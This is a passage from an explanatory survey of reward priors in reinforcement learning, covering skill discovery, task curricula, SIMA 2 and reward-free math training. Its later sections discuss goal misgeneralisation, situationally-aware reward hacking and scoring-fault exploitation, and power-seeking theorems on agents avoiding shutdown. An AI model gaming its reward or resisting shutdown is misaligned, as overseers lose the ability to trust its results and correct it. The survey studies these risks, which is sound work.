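The undiscounted sum of these rewards over an episode is (φ(end) − φ(start)) · z, because the middle terms cancel. A skill therefore earns a high reward by ending far from the start in the direction z. The constraint on φ limits the distance between two states under φ to at most the number of steps it takes to travel between them.

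Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor, 50 steps from each end, and one of its joints starts three steps from either extreme. The robot has two skills, z = 1 and z = −1, and φ is a single number. Each skill's total reward can reach 50 if φ is the robot's position in the corridor, but only 3 if φ is the joint's angle. METRA therefore favours walking over moving the joint, whereas the mutual information is at most 1 bit in either case.

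METRA assumes that people will care most about the features of the world that take longest to change. If the robot also has a dial that takes 500 steps to turn from the middle to either end, METRA will favour turning the dial over walking. It will give very little weight to pressing an alarm button one step away, even if people care a lot about whether the robot presses it. The designer no longer has to choose the state variables, but METRA still ranks them by how long they take to change.

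The assumption seems to work well for walking robots. Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments: an ant, a cheetah, a quadruped, a humanoid and a kitchen. In the last three, the agents saw only camera images. Only METRA learned varied ways for the quadruped and the humanoid to move around. Methods that only seek out new states did poorly even on the ant, because they can keep finding new combinations of joint angles without travelling anywhere.

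The tests suited METRA's assumption, though. In four of the five environments, the measure of success was how much ground the robot covered. Park and colleagues also coloured the floor so that the quadruped and the humanoid could work out their location from the images. This was reasonable, but it was another decision about what the state should contain.

### VISR and white-noise rewards

*VISR*, short for variational intrinsic successor features, combines skill discovery with successor features. It works as follows:

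1. Draw a direction z at random.
2. Train the policy for z to earn the reward φ(s) · z, where φ(s) is the list of features of state s.
3. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
4. Adjust the features to increase φ(s) · z in those states.

The method is derived from mutual information. It assumes that the probability of a skill z, given a state s, is proportional to exp(φ(s) · z), so a state is evidence for a skill when its features φ(s) point in the same direction as z. The method was not designed to maximise return on any distribution of tasks.

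Ollivier shows that they almost did. If rewards are white noise and the agent computes its task code as in successor features, the expected return on a new task is

(1/(1 − γ)) × average of φ(s) · z

where the average covers random codes z and the states that each code's policy visits. VISR's second step raises this quantity by changing the policy, and its fourth step raises it by changing the features.

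The match isn't exact because of scaling. To maximise the expected return, the program should draw z from a normal distribution whose spread adjusts to the features. VISR instead fixes the lengths of both z and φ(s) at 1. If the agent has only one feature, every room must therefore have a value of 1 or −1. The best use of one feature under white noise is to compare two rooms and ignore the others, but VISR can only divide the rooms into two groups, which lowers the expected reward from 0.564 to 0.399 per step.

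So a method that appears to make no assumption about tasks trains an agent in almost the same way as a white-noise prior. Ollivier thinks this justifies some of VISR's design choices that had looked arbitrary. The result also means VISR has an implicit reward prior, which a designer should compare with the tasks people are likely to set. The proof covers VISR's linear features but not a general discriminator network like DIAYN's.

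### Empowerment and even coverage

Other methods learn a single policy that is a good starting point. The *empowerment* of a state is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's next actions and the state they lead to. If the dynamics are deterministic, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in a given number of steps. In the building with four doors, the hall has an empowerment of 2 bits, and each room has 0 because the agent can't leave it. An agent with empowerment as its reward would stay in the hall if it could. Staying there is sensible preparation when any room might matter, but much less useful if nearly every request will be for A.

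In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) used empowerment as a pretraining reward in a small grid world. Over long horizons, an agent can reach almost every state from anywhere, so all states have about the same empowerment. The researchers therefore summed empowerment over many horizons, giving longer ones less weight.

This pretraining clearly sped up later learning with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm for training policies, but gave no clear improvement with PPO, a more advanced one. Schneider and colleagues suggest that empowerment makes learning less noisy, which helps less when the algorithm already reduces noise in other ways.

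They also tested a policy that visits states evenly, which they equate with the best starting point in the 2021 theorem. REINFORCE learned faster from this policy than without pretraining, but starting from the policy that sought out high-empowerment states worked even better. The two findings are compatible because the theorem concerns the worst reward function, whereas this test combined results from every goal in the grid.

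*Coverage* methods try to spread the agent's time evenly across all the states it can reach. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues, 2026) introduces ROVER, which does this in a finite environment by minimising Σₛ d(s)². This sum is 0.82 for the policy that always goes to A and about 0.21, the lowest possible value in the building, for one that picks a door at random.

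An even spread, like uniform search, depends on how the designer describes the world, so splitting room D into two states again draws the agent there. DIAYN has a similar bias. In a grid world, its best skills divide the states into equal shares, and each skill covers its share evenly, so large areas get more skills than small ones. In larger environments, ROVER learns a measure of similarity between states and discourages the agent from spending time in similar ones. It can treat the two halves of D as nearly the same place, but then the similarity measure determines which differences matter.

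In tests on a maze and a series of connected rooms, ROVER covered the whole environment with far fewer samples than rival methods, including the skill-discovery method CIC. After pretraining, its final policy could cover everything again with about a tenth as many samples. Pratticò and colleagues found that rival methods often visited many states during training but ended with policies that stayed in one area. Sampling different skills didn't fully solve this for CIC, because its skills could still spend too long in some rooms. However, the researchers designed the environments around narrow passages and hard-to-reach areas that expose this failure, and all of them were small, with only four actions.

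### Whether the skills help on later tasks

Eysenbach and colleagues tested DIAYN's skills on standard tasks for the cheetah, hopper and ant. For each task, they took the skill that already earned the most and trained it further with the real reward. All three robots learned faster than from scratch, but the comparison left out the pretraining steps. Leaving them out is fair if only the reward is hard to measure, or if many later tasks reuse the same pretraining, but not for a single task on a physical robot, where every movement takes time.

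They also trained a second policy to choose a new skill every 10 or 100 steps. The cheetah learned to jump hurdles and the ant learned to visit five points in order. Both did better than with several standard algorithms that had no learned skills to use. DIAYN was less reliable at copying demonstrations. It reproduced three out of four behaviours, including a flip, but failed at a handstand.

Park and colleagues gave METRA and four rival skill-discovery methods a similar second policy and kept the skills fixed. METRA did best or nearly best on all five later tasks. It can also reach a target state g from state s without further training, by choosing the skill that points in the direction φ(g) − φ(s). On five sets of such goals, it beat LEXA, a leading method for reaching goals without supervision. These tests are good evidence that METRA's skills are more useful for moving around than those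 of earlier methods. But all of METRA's tests used the same few simulated robots and the kitchen, and Park and colleagues note that they didn't try very different environments such as Atari games.

It is harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from the skills themselves. In two of Gupta and colleagues' three environments, pretraining helped even with rewards from a random network. Pratticò and colleagues report that ROVER's single exploring policy led to better learning on later tasks than standard reward-free methods did. They think the most important factor is whether the agent reaches the reward at all. In a maze with one hidden reward, a policy that visits every corridor may be enough to find it. But a robot that has to do a handstand needs a precise sequence of movements, and neither exploring evenly nor learning a set of recognisable skills guarantees that it will have practised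 them.

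## Where large task distributions come from and what they have produced

A person can write a few reward functions by hand, but large training runs may need millions of tasks. Designers get these tasks from programs that generate goals, recordings of human movement, the agent itself, and suggestions by people or language models. Each source produces some goals far more often than others, so it acts as a reward prior even if nobody writes the prior down.

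### Goals from a generator

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a simulated 3D environment from the AI laboratory DeepMind. A program generates each task by combining a world (the terrain, objects and starting positions), a goal for each of up to three players, and policies for the players other than the agent being trained.

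The program builds goals from yes-or-no statements about the current state, such as "a player is holding a purple sphere" or "a cube is not on the grey floor". It joins statements with "and" to form options, then joins options with "or" to form a goal. One example is "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it". The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step when its goal is true and 0 otherwise. It reads the goal as a task code but doesn't observe the rewards.

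In the building with four doors, statements like "I am in room A" would give 16 goals, one for each set of acceptable rooms. One of them is "anywhere but C", which goal-reaching rewards can't express. Task 2 is not among them because it rewards A more than B, and these goals reward every acceptable room equally.

After training, the agent earned some reward on every held-out test level that a person could solve. It also played capture the flag reasonably well, though that game wasn't among the 700,000 it had trained on. When the agent didn't know how to reach its goal, it often tried things until it recognised that the goal had been met. Training it for another 100 million steps on a new task took about 30 minutes and could raise its score dramatically, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely.

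"Some reward" is a weak standard, since an agent could meet it by achieving its goal for one step out of 900. Capture the flag was also less new than it sounds, because the red player's goal of getting two cubes onto the grey floor uses the same kinds of statement as the training goals. The result is still impressive, because the agent had to work out a strategy against an opponent, but it is only evidence that the agent can handle new combinations of familiar parts.

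### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

Most tasks from a large generator are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from. Stooke and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a fixed distribution of tasks didn't succeed, so their program kept changing the tasks as the agents improved.

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, extended this work with an agent called AdA. The team added rules to XLand that change what objects do. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment. It gets several trials at each task and remembers the earlier ones, which makes this a form of meta-reinforcement learning.

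The better of the team's two methods for choosing tasks works as follows:

1. The program keeps an archive of the tasks on which it estimates that the agent has the most regret.
2. Some of the time, it draws a task from the archive and trains the agent on it.
3. The rest of the time, it draws a new task from the pool and only evaluates the agent. If the estimated regret is higher than the lowest in the archive, the new task replaces that one.

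Regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return, is a better basis for choosing tasks than low scores. If room D is locked and there is no key, an agent that has to reach D always scores 0, so a program that chose the tasks with the lowest scores would keep choosing this one. But the best possible return is also 0, so the regret is 0, and a program that chose by regret would drop the task. In practice the best possible return is unknown, and the program has to estimate regret from the agent's prediction errors.

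AdA's score improved with more trials on over 80 percent of 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved from trial to trial about as quickly as human players. Both methods of choosing tasks did much better than drawing them uniformly.

The team also compared two pools of training tasks. The larger had 25 billion tasks, from 50,000 worlds and 500,000 games, and the smaller had 200 million, from 4,000 worlds and 50,000 games. Agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on held-out tasks, and the gap was wider for the larger of two networks. This is good evidence that variety helps, but it doesn't show which kind, because the larger pool had more worlds as well as more games, and each game includes both a goal and the rules for objects. Each result also came from a single training run.

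Even 25 billion tasks don't cover every skill well. In one hand-designed task, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another. People could solve it but AdA couldn't, and the team notes that this situation is extremely rare in XLand.

A curriculum also changes the reward prior during training, because it weights tasks by how much the agent still has to learn, regardless of how likely people are to request them. Suppose 90 percent of future requests will be for room A, which is easy to reach. Once the agent has mastered A, the program stops assigning it and spends the remaining time on harder rooms. This works if the agent remembers how to reach A. If it forgets, the program won't correct this until it happens to draw A again and measures the regret.

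### Human movement as a source of goals

Random goals are less useful for a robot with legs, because most combinations of joint movements end in a fall. Hu, Armengol Urpí and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, found this problem when training forward-backward representations on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot collected its own training data, at first by following random task codes. The data came to cover a narrower range of movements, the robot's performance got worse, and it dragged its feet.

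Recordings of people can help train agents with humanlike bodies. Hu and colleagues describe two examples from 2025. Tirinzoni and colleagues used motion-capture recordings to guide what a humanoid agent explored and how it moved while it learned policies for many possible rewards. Li and colleagues then applied this kind of method to a physical humanoid robot in BFM-Zero.

Motion-capture recordings direct the agent towards movements worth practising, such as standing, stepping and turning, rather than the many that end in a fall. Using them means assuming that future requests will resemble what people do when recorded. This is a good assumption for a robot that has to walk around a house, but it is less useful if the robot's body can do things that a human body can't. For example, no recording will show a neck turning all the way round, even though looking backwards while walking forwards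 might be very useful.

Large motion-capture datasets aren't readily available for four-legged robots, so Hu and colleagues chose targets from the robot's own recorded states, favouring rare ones. Their program estimated how common each state was and, in their main setting, weighted it by the inverse square of that estimate. If 90 percent of the recorded states showed slow walking and 10 percent showed fast walking, the program would pick fast walking about 90 percent of the time. It used this method for 80 percent of the task codes and drew the rest at random.

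Hu and colleagues compared their method with alternatives on 17 velocity tasks and 17 body-tilting tasks for a robot. Their method had the highest average score on the velocity tasks and about matched the best alternative on tilting. It helped most with extreme requests, such as high speeds and large tilts, but did worse than simpler methods on small tilts. They suggest that random exploration already covers small tilts well because they are close to the starting position, while their method focuses more on the extremes.

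The same policies worked on a physical Unitree Go2 robot without further training. It followed joystick commands and could combine them, for example by walking forward with its body pitched at 15 degrees.

This training used no task reward or motion-capture recordings, but it relied on several assumptions about the tasks. For the velocity tests, the program measured a state's rarity only by the robot's horizontal velocity and ignored states in which the robot tilted by more than 21.5 degrees. For the tilting tests, it measured rarity by orientation and kept those states. An extra reward discouraged unnatural walking. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they restricted exploration to what was relevant for the tasks. The method could in principle use the full state, but estimating how common a state is gets harder as the state includes more measurements.

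### Goals at the edge of the agent's ability

An agent can also choose its own goals and use its successes and failures to decide what to practise next. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, presents a method of this kind called ULEE. It trains an agent that gets no task code and has to find out what earns a reward, as AdA finds out hidden rules. Training repeats four steps:

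1. A separate *goal-search policy* moves through an environment, and the program notes some of the states it visits as possible goals. This policy earns more reward for reaching states that the main agent would find difficult.
2. A network predicts how difficult each possible goal is for the main agent.
3. The program picks a goal at random from those with a predicted difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9.
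4. The main agent spends a series of episodes on that goal, remembering what it did and what rewards it got. Its results then help to train the network that predicts difficulty.

The difficulty of a goal is the agent's failure rate in the last few episodes of the series, after it has had time to explore. Earlier methods mostly used the agent's immediate performance, which can be misleading. Suppose the agent can enter one of the four rooms per episode, without being told which is the goal. However well it has trained, it can succeed in the first episode only a quarter of the time, but if it remembers where it has been, it always succeeds from the fourth episode on. Measuring difficulty by the first episode gives 0.75, so the program would keep setting this problem after the agent had nothing left to learn, while measuring it by the last few episodes gives 0, so the program moves on to other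 problems.

Pappalardo tested ULEE in small grid worlds based on XLand, with 100,000 held-out combinations of goals, rules and objects for each of three benchmarks. Within 20 episodes, the agent reached more than twice as many unseen goals as DIAYN's skills or random behaviour. Over 30 episodes, its average return rose up to threefold. ULEE also kept improving as pretraining continued to 5 billion steps, while DIAYN levelled off or got worse.

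The test suits ULEE better than DIAYN because ULEE trains its agent to explore and adapt over a series of episodes, whereas DIAYN can adapt only by trying every skill and keeping the best one. But ULEE also gave the agent a better start for longer training. When Pappalardo trained agents with real rewards on a fixed set of 2,048 tasks, those pretrained with ULEE stayed ahead for the full billion steps. Pretraining with DIAYN gave at most a small initial advantage, which soon disappeared.

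In two of the three benchmarks, ULEE's agent earned no return on 60 percent of the tasks, even after it had time to adapt.

The designer still has to define what counts as a goal. Pappalardo tried two definitions. In the first, the agent reaches a goal when the grid contains the right number of each kind of object. In the second, it has to reproduce the exact layout of the grid, including its own position. The table shows average returns on some standard tasks with new room layouts, after 20 episodes of adaptation.

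| Task | Random behaviour | DIAYN, object counts | DIAYN, exact layout | ULEE, object counts | ULEE, exact layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a square in an empty 16 × 16 room | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Reach a square somewhere in four rooms | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

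With object counts, ULEE's agent was by far the best at unlocking doors and picking things up, but it did poorly in the large empty room. This is probably because walking across an empty room doesn't change any counts, so the agent never practised reaching a particular place for its own sake. With exact layouts, standing in a different place counted as a new goal. The empty-room results varied a lot between the four training runs, but the differences on the door tasks are much too large to be due to chance.

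Pappalardo says that the definition "encodes an inductive bias into which behaviors are worth mastering". The designer has therefore already decided what the goals are about, and ULEE selects how hard they are. The parts of the program that set goals also had access to the whole grid during pretraining, while the agent observed only a small area around itself. That full view wouldn't be available to a robot in an ordinary building.

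### Goals that people invent and language models propose

It makes sense to ask people what an agent should practise if it is going to work for them. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes to measure general intelligence with all the games that people could invent and enjoy, giving more weight to those that people are more likely to create and pass on. The paper contrasts this with universal distributions of tasks, which put most of their weight on games that nobody would build or want to play.

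This is the kind of assumption that the no-free-lunch theorems make necessary, because it favours tasks that humans find interesting. It is also biased, because people design games to be fun and learnable, whereas many jobs are dull and give little feedback. Someone checking invoices, for example, may not learn of a mistake for months. The paper proposes a way to test agents and takes only a small first step towards it, so it doesn't show whether training on such games would help.

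Google DeepMind has used people's suggestions in training. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent, based on Google's Gemini models, that plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent first learned to imitate recordings of people playing, paired with language instructions, and then trained by reinforcement learning.

To get tasks for this second stage, the team placed people at random points in the games and asked them to suggest several things to do from there. It found more tasks by searching the recordings for moments when a player had achieved something that a program could check. It then removed tasks that a person couldn't finish within a time limit. Each filter narrows the prior over tasks, so the agent practised short tasks that a person would think of after looking around for a while and that a program can verify.

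The SIMA Team also used Gemini to suggest tasks and judge the results. One Gemini model is shown the game and generates an instruction that the agent can probably carry out. Another scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of examples. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. Nobody has to write a reward function, and the designer can change the distribution of tasks by rewriting the prompt to Gemini.

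The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking village-building game that the agent hadn't trained on. To study improvement separately from the choice of tasks, the team first used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. Scores rose with each round of training until they passed 50 on every task, and some matched or exceeded human players' scores.

This shows that an agent can keep improving on new tasks without a hand-written reward. It is weaker evidence of general ability, because the agent was tested on the tasks it had practised. Gemini also produced both the training rewards and the measured scores, so part of the increase could reflect behaviour that Gemini rates too highly. Pappalardo suggests that ULEE could use similar models to bring its goals closer to what people care about, but ULEE would then also depend on a model's judgements.

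### What success in unseen games can show

SIMA 2 could already complete some tasks in ASKA before it practiced there. The SIMA Team tested it on ASKA and on 50 kinds of task in Minecraft, another game it hadn't trained on. Its success rates were over 10 percent higher than those of its predecessor, SIMA 1. In Minecraft, it completed 26 kinds of task, and SIMA 1 completed two. On their first attempts, people who had never played these games completed about 19 percent of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32 percent of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The team warns against reading much into direct comparisons with people, because people often ran out of time, whereas the agent explored badly.

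We can't tell how much of this came from the variety of goals in training, because too many other things changed as well. SIMA 2 started from a Gemini model trained on huge amounts of text and images, including a great deal about Minecraft, while SIMA 1 did not start from such a model. SIMA 2 also had new training data and a stage of reinforcement learning.

Prior knowledge wasn't enough on its own. Without any game training, the Gemini model that SIMA 2 is based on succeeded on only 3.2 percent of tasks in the ten training environments, and a larger Gemini model succeeded on 7 percent. These figures don't show which part of the training mattered, because it taught the agent how to use a mouse as well as how to pursue many different goals.

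These causes are also hard to separate in other game-playing agents. *NitroGen* (2026) presents an agent that learned by imitating players in 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On unseen games, its success rate was up to 52 percent higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch. The agent learned without a reward function, although the players it imitated were pursuing their own goals.

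*Odysseus* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent on only five levels of *Super Mario Land*, starting from a model pretrained on images and text. The paper reports clear signs of improvement on the game's other levels and on the 32 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* The two games look different but have much the same goal, so an agent can transfer between them without having trained on varied goals.

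The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly notes that a single network that plays many games has shown it can store many skills, but that its ability to play an unfamiliar game must be tested separately. It cites a small language model that learned from rule-based programs in two or three browser games. On the first task in each of two new games, the model succeeded in 26 and 24 out of 30 runs, compared with at most 19 and 12 for the alternatives.

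Even a good score on such a test wouldn't show how much the varied rewards helped, because an unfamiliar game has new dynamics, images and menus as well as a new goal. An agent might do well because it has pursued many goals, trained in many environments, or read about the game.

To separate these causes, researchers would have to train copies of one model in the same environments for the same time, changing only the number and kind of reward functions. They would then test every copy on the same unseen goals. The ant-maze experiment with Functional Reward Encoding came close to this on a small scale, using agents with no pretrained knowledge.

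### Varied training for language models

This kind of comparison has become more urgent because companies increasingly train language models by reinforcement learning on large collections of tasks that a program can grade. Each task has its own reward function, and the instruction serves as the task code.

*Stratagem* (2026) compares language models trained by playing one game against themselves with models trained the same way on several games. Training on several games gave the best result on six of nine benchmarks, which included competition mathematics. Training on one game was better where the skill it taught closely matched the test.

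The ant-maze agents showed the same pattern, but the gains here are small. The largest reported gains were 6.7 percent on problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, and 2.5 percent on problems from another competition. If these are percentage points, they come to about two questions out of 30 and one out of 40. Variation between training runs could easily produce differences of that size.

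According to *GameWorld* (2026), a set of tests for game-playing agents, the larger WebGym project also found that more diverse training environments directly improved performance in unfamiliar ones. It trained agents on 300,000 realistic web tasks. As in XLand, adding environments usually adds new kinds of goal too, so this result is better evidence for varied training in general than for varied rewards in particular.

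Unlike the shortage of practice time in the ant maze, *interference* can make an agent worse at something it could already do. It can happen when the agent trains on new tasks, because all the tasks share the same network weights. An update that improves performance on one task may change weights that another relies on.

The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 on code, mathematics and science questions before and after its game training. The table shows the change in score relative to the original Gemini model.

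| Test | After imitating players | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Advanced science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The team describes these losses as minor, which seems generous given that mathematics performance fell by a quarter after the first stage. The losses occurred even though the team had mixed the game data with some of the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on, which it found crucial for keeping the model's abilities. Still, the agent kept most of its skill in mathematics, code and science. During reinforcement learning on many game tasks, its mathematics performance partly recovered, while its code and science performance slipped further.

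Tasks that share skills can help one another, as several games seem to have helped with mathematics in *Stratagem*, but tasks that have little in common, such as moving a mouse and solving equations, compete for the same weights. A designer can't tell from the number of tasks which effect will be larger.

### Mathematics without an answer key

Grading a task usually requires knowing the right answer. In *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) tested whether language models can improve at mathematics without being graded against known answers. They based rewards only on the models' own output, such as a higher reward for confident answers or for short ones.

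The simplest reward, −T/T_max, worked best in most of the tests. T is the length of the answer and T_max is the maximum length allowed. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers, and training makes the shorter ones more likely. The reward does not depend on whether an answer is correct.

The table gives the average percentage of problems that each model solved at the first attempt, across six sets of problems.

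| Model | Before training | Trained with correct answers | Trained to be brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.7 | 51.0 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.0 | 62.6 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9 | 47.4 | 44.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9 | 26.4 | Collapsed |

Rewarding short answers improved the two Qwen models as much as rewarding correct ones. The larger model's score also rose from 9.2 to 36.7 percent on problems from the 2026 AIME, which it can't have memorised because they appeared after its release. The Llama model got worse from the start with every reward that ignored correctness.

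Rewarding a model for brevity can raise or lower its accuracy, depending on how accurate its short answers already are. Suppose a model gives short and long answers equally often, and 80 percent of its short answers and 40 percent of its long ones are right. Its overall accuracy is 60 percent, and training it to be brief can raise that to 80. If only 20 percent of its short answers were right, the same training could lower its accuracy from 30 percent to 20.

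Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between models to how well each model could reason before this training. This is plausible, since the DeepSeek model is based on Llama but had learned from a stronger model's reasoning. It improved briefly before it collapsed. But the models differ in many other ways, and even training with correct answers barely helped Llama.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that Qwen also improved partly because shorter answers were less likely to be cut off. In the main tests, answers were limited to about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With twice that limit, the untrained Qwen3-8B did much better. On one standard set of problems, the share it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 80.5 to 91.9 percent. Training it to be brief added 13.7 points to that share under the tighter limit, but only 3.9 under the looser one.

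The method still needed some correct answers. Every run collapsed if it went on long enough, so Zhang and colleagues stopped each one when its accuracy on a separate set of problems was highest, which they could measure only with an answer key. Without one, a designer wouldn't know when to stop. The reward wouldn't reveal the collapse, because it favors short answers and an empty answer is the shortest possible.

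## What goals the trained agent ends up with

The returns of an agent trained on many reward functions may not show which goal it has learned, because an agent can earn the same returns on all of them while pursuing any of several goals. A similar problem arises with the models that Zhang and colleagues rewarded for brevity. These models got better at mathematics for a while, so anyone who saw only their test scores might have thought they were being rewarded for correct answers. Langosco and colleagues define a goal as whatever an agent competently acts towards when its surroundings change, which suggests that we can tell these goals apart by changing the surroundings and observing what the agent does.

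### Three policies with the same return

In the building with four doors, suppose the task code specifies one room and the agent earns 1 for every step there. During training, a green light comes on in that room so that the engineers can follow what is happening. Sensors in the rooms send the agent's location to a scoring program. Three policies earn the full return of 9 in every episode. The first goes to the room that the code specifies. The second goes wherever the scoring program will award points. The third goes to the room with the green light, which is a *correlate* of the goal, something that accompanies it in training.

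The table shows where each policy goes if somebody changes the building after training, assuming the agent knows about any sensor faults.

| Situation when the code names A | Pursue the goal shown | Pursue a high score | Pursue the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | A | A | A |
| The light is in B | A | A | B |
| A sensor fault moves the points to D | A | D | A |
| The scoring program is off | A | No preference | A |

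Going to B in the second row is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe this as competently pursuing an undesired goal that led to good performance in training. They stress that it can happen even when the designer's reward is correct. The formal definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also requires the agent to remain capable in the new situation, so a robot that just gets lost doesn't count.

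The best-known case comes from the video game CoinRun. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same location. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

An agent can follow the light without knowing that it is being scored, but to pursue a high score by going to D, it has to know how the scoring works. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls it "situationally-aware reward hacking" when a policy exploits human fallibility to gain reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that tampering with the reward can also be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation.

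### What varying the reward can rule out

An agent that trains only on task 1 may learn to go to the red room instead of room A. Training equally often on all four codes rules out both fixed targets, and any other that isn't best under every reward function in the prior.

The green light remains a possible goal for the agent because it moves with the real one. The designer has to put the light in the wrong room occasionally to rule it out. If this happens in 1 percent of episodes, the policy that follows the light averages 8.91 instead of 9, a loss so small that training may be slow to correct it. But the policy's regret in those episodes is 9, so a program that picks tasks by regret would set them repeatedly.

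*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a remedy based on this idea. Its tests include game levels where pursuing the true goal requires different behavior from pursuing a correlate of it. Policies that earned little true reward on these levels tended to earn more of a reward for the correlate, although no policy had been trained on that reward. They had therefore kept their skills but were using them to pursue the wrong goal.

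However much the designer varies the tasks, any step that helps with all of them stays the same. If every room is locked and the keys are in the hall, "collect every key in sight, then go to the named room" may do as well in training as "collect the key you need". An agent that has learned the first rule could spend a whole episode picking up keys in a hall that contains hundreds. Researchers have seen something like this in an agent trained to open chests. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the agent collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

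All the tasks also have some form of scoring. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) imagines an agent that learns to use a computer by playing thousands of games, many of which display a score. If somebody later added a score counter to its office chat program, the agent might neglect its work to make the number go up. Playing more games would strengthen this tendency if they all had counters.

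Scoring errors make the problem worse, because training then favours pursuing a score over pursuing the goal shown. If the sensor fault occurs in 1 percent of training episodes, the policy that goes to the named room averages 8.91, while a policy that detects the fault and goes to D still earns 9. Picking tasks by regret would add to this bias, because the program measures regret in points and would keep returning to the faulty episodes.

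### What most reward functions favour

Some researchers think money, influence and staying switched on are useful for many goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into theorems about which actions are best under most reward functions.

For example, suppose builders replace the four doors with two. Door 1 opens into a lobby that leads to rooms A, B and C, and door 2 opens into a lobby that leads only to D. The lobbies give no reward, every room is two steps from the hall, and the agent stays in the room it picks. If each room's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, all four rooms are equally likely to have the highest reward, so door 1 is best for three quarters of reward functions.

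Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over r of (V(s) − r(s))

where V(s) is the best return that the agent can get from s under the reward function r. Subtracting r(s) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the example, if rewards are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the first lobby's power is the average of the highest of three draws, which is 0.75. The second lobby's power is 0.5.

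How often each door is best depends heavily on the prior. If there is a 70 percent chance that the only reward is in D, door 2 is best 70 percent of the time. Turner and colleagues therefore define "most" in a way that doesn't depend on a particular prior. They take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its values among the states. The four rewards in task 2 are 1, 0.8, 0 and −1, and there are 24 ways to assign them to the rooms. In 18 of these, the highest reward is behind door 1.

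The proof starts with any arrangement that makes door 2 best, which means the highest reward is in D. Swapping D's reward with that of A, B or C gives three different arrangements that make door 1 best, and no two starting arrangements lead to the same one. So at least three arrangements favour door 1 for each one that favours door 2.

If D means being switched off permanently, most of these reward functions favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved that, in a small environment, avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the shuffled versions of any reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised this lower bound to three quarters. Both results concern long-run average reward.

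"Power" in these theorems is only the ability to get more of whatever the reward function rewards. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek power to save the whales. He also distinguishes between finding something useful and pursuing it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The theorems allow for such scruples, since a reward function can penalise robbery, but they don't establish how likely a trained agent is to have them.

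### Counting only the goals that fit the training

A more basic objection is that nobody trains an agent by picking a reward function at random. Thorstad argues that an agent acts on the values it has, and that what it would do if those values were shuffled has little bearing on its behaviour. An agent that values D most will take door 2, even though 18 of the 24 arrangements favour door 1. The count would matter if training could easily have produced any of the other arrangements, but the theorems don't address whether it could.

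He also proposes Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland replaces the off state and is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there.

In the building, dividing D into nine alcoves with independent rewards would make door 2 best for three quarters (9 out of 12) of reward functions. Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If they accept this result, designers have an easy way to keep agents harmless. If they reply that a sensible agent would value all the alcoves about equally, they are no longer counting states to predict what agents want.

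Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accept that training shapes an agent's goals and consider only those in a *training-compatible goal set*. This set contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In CoinRun, it includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

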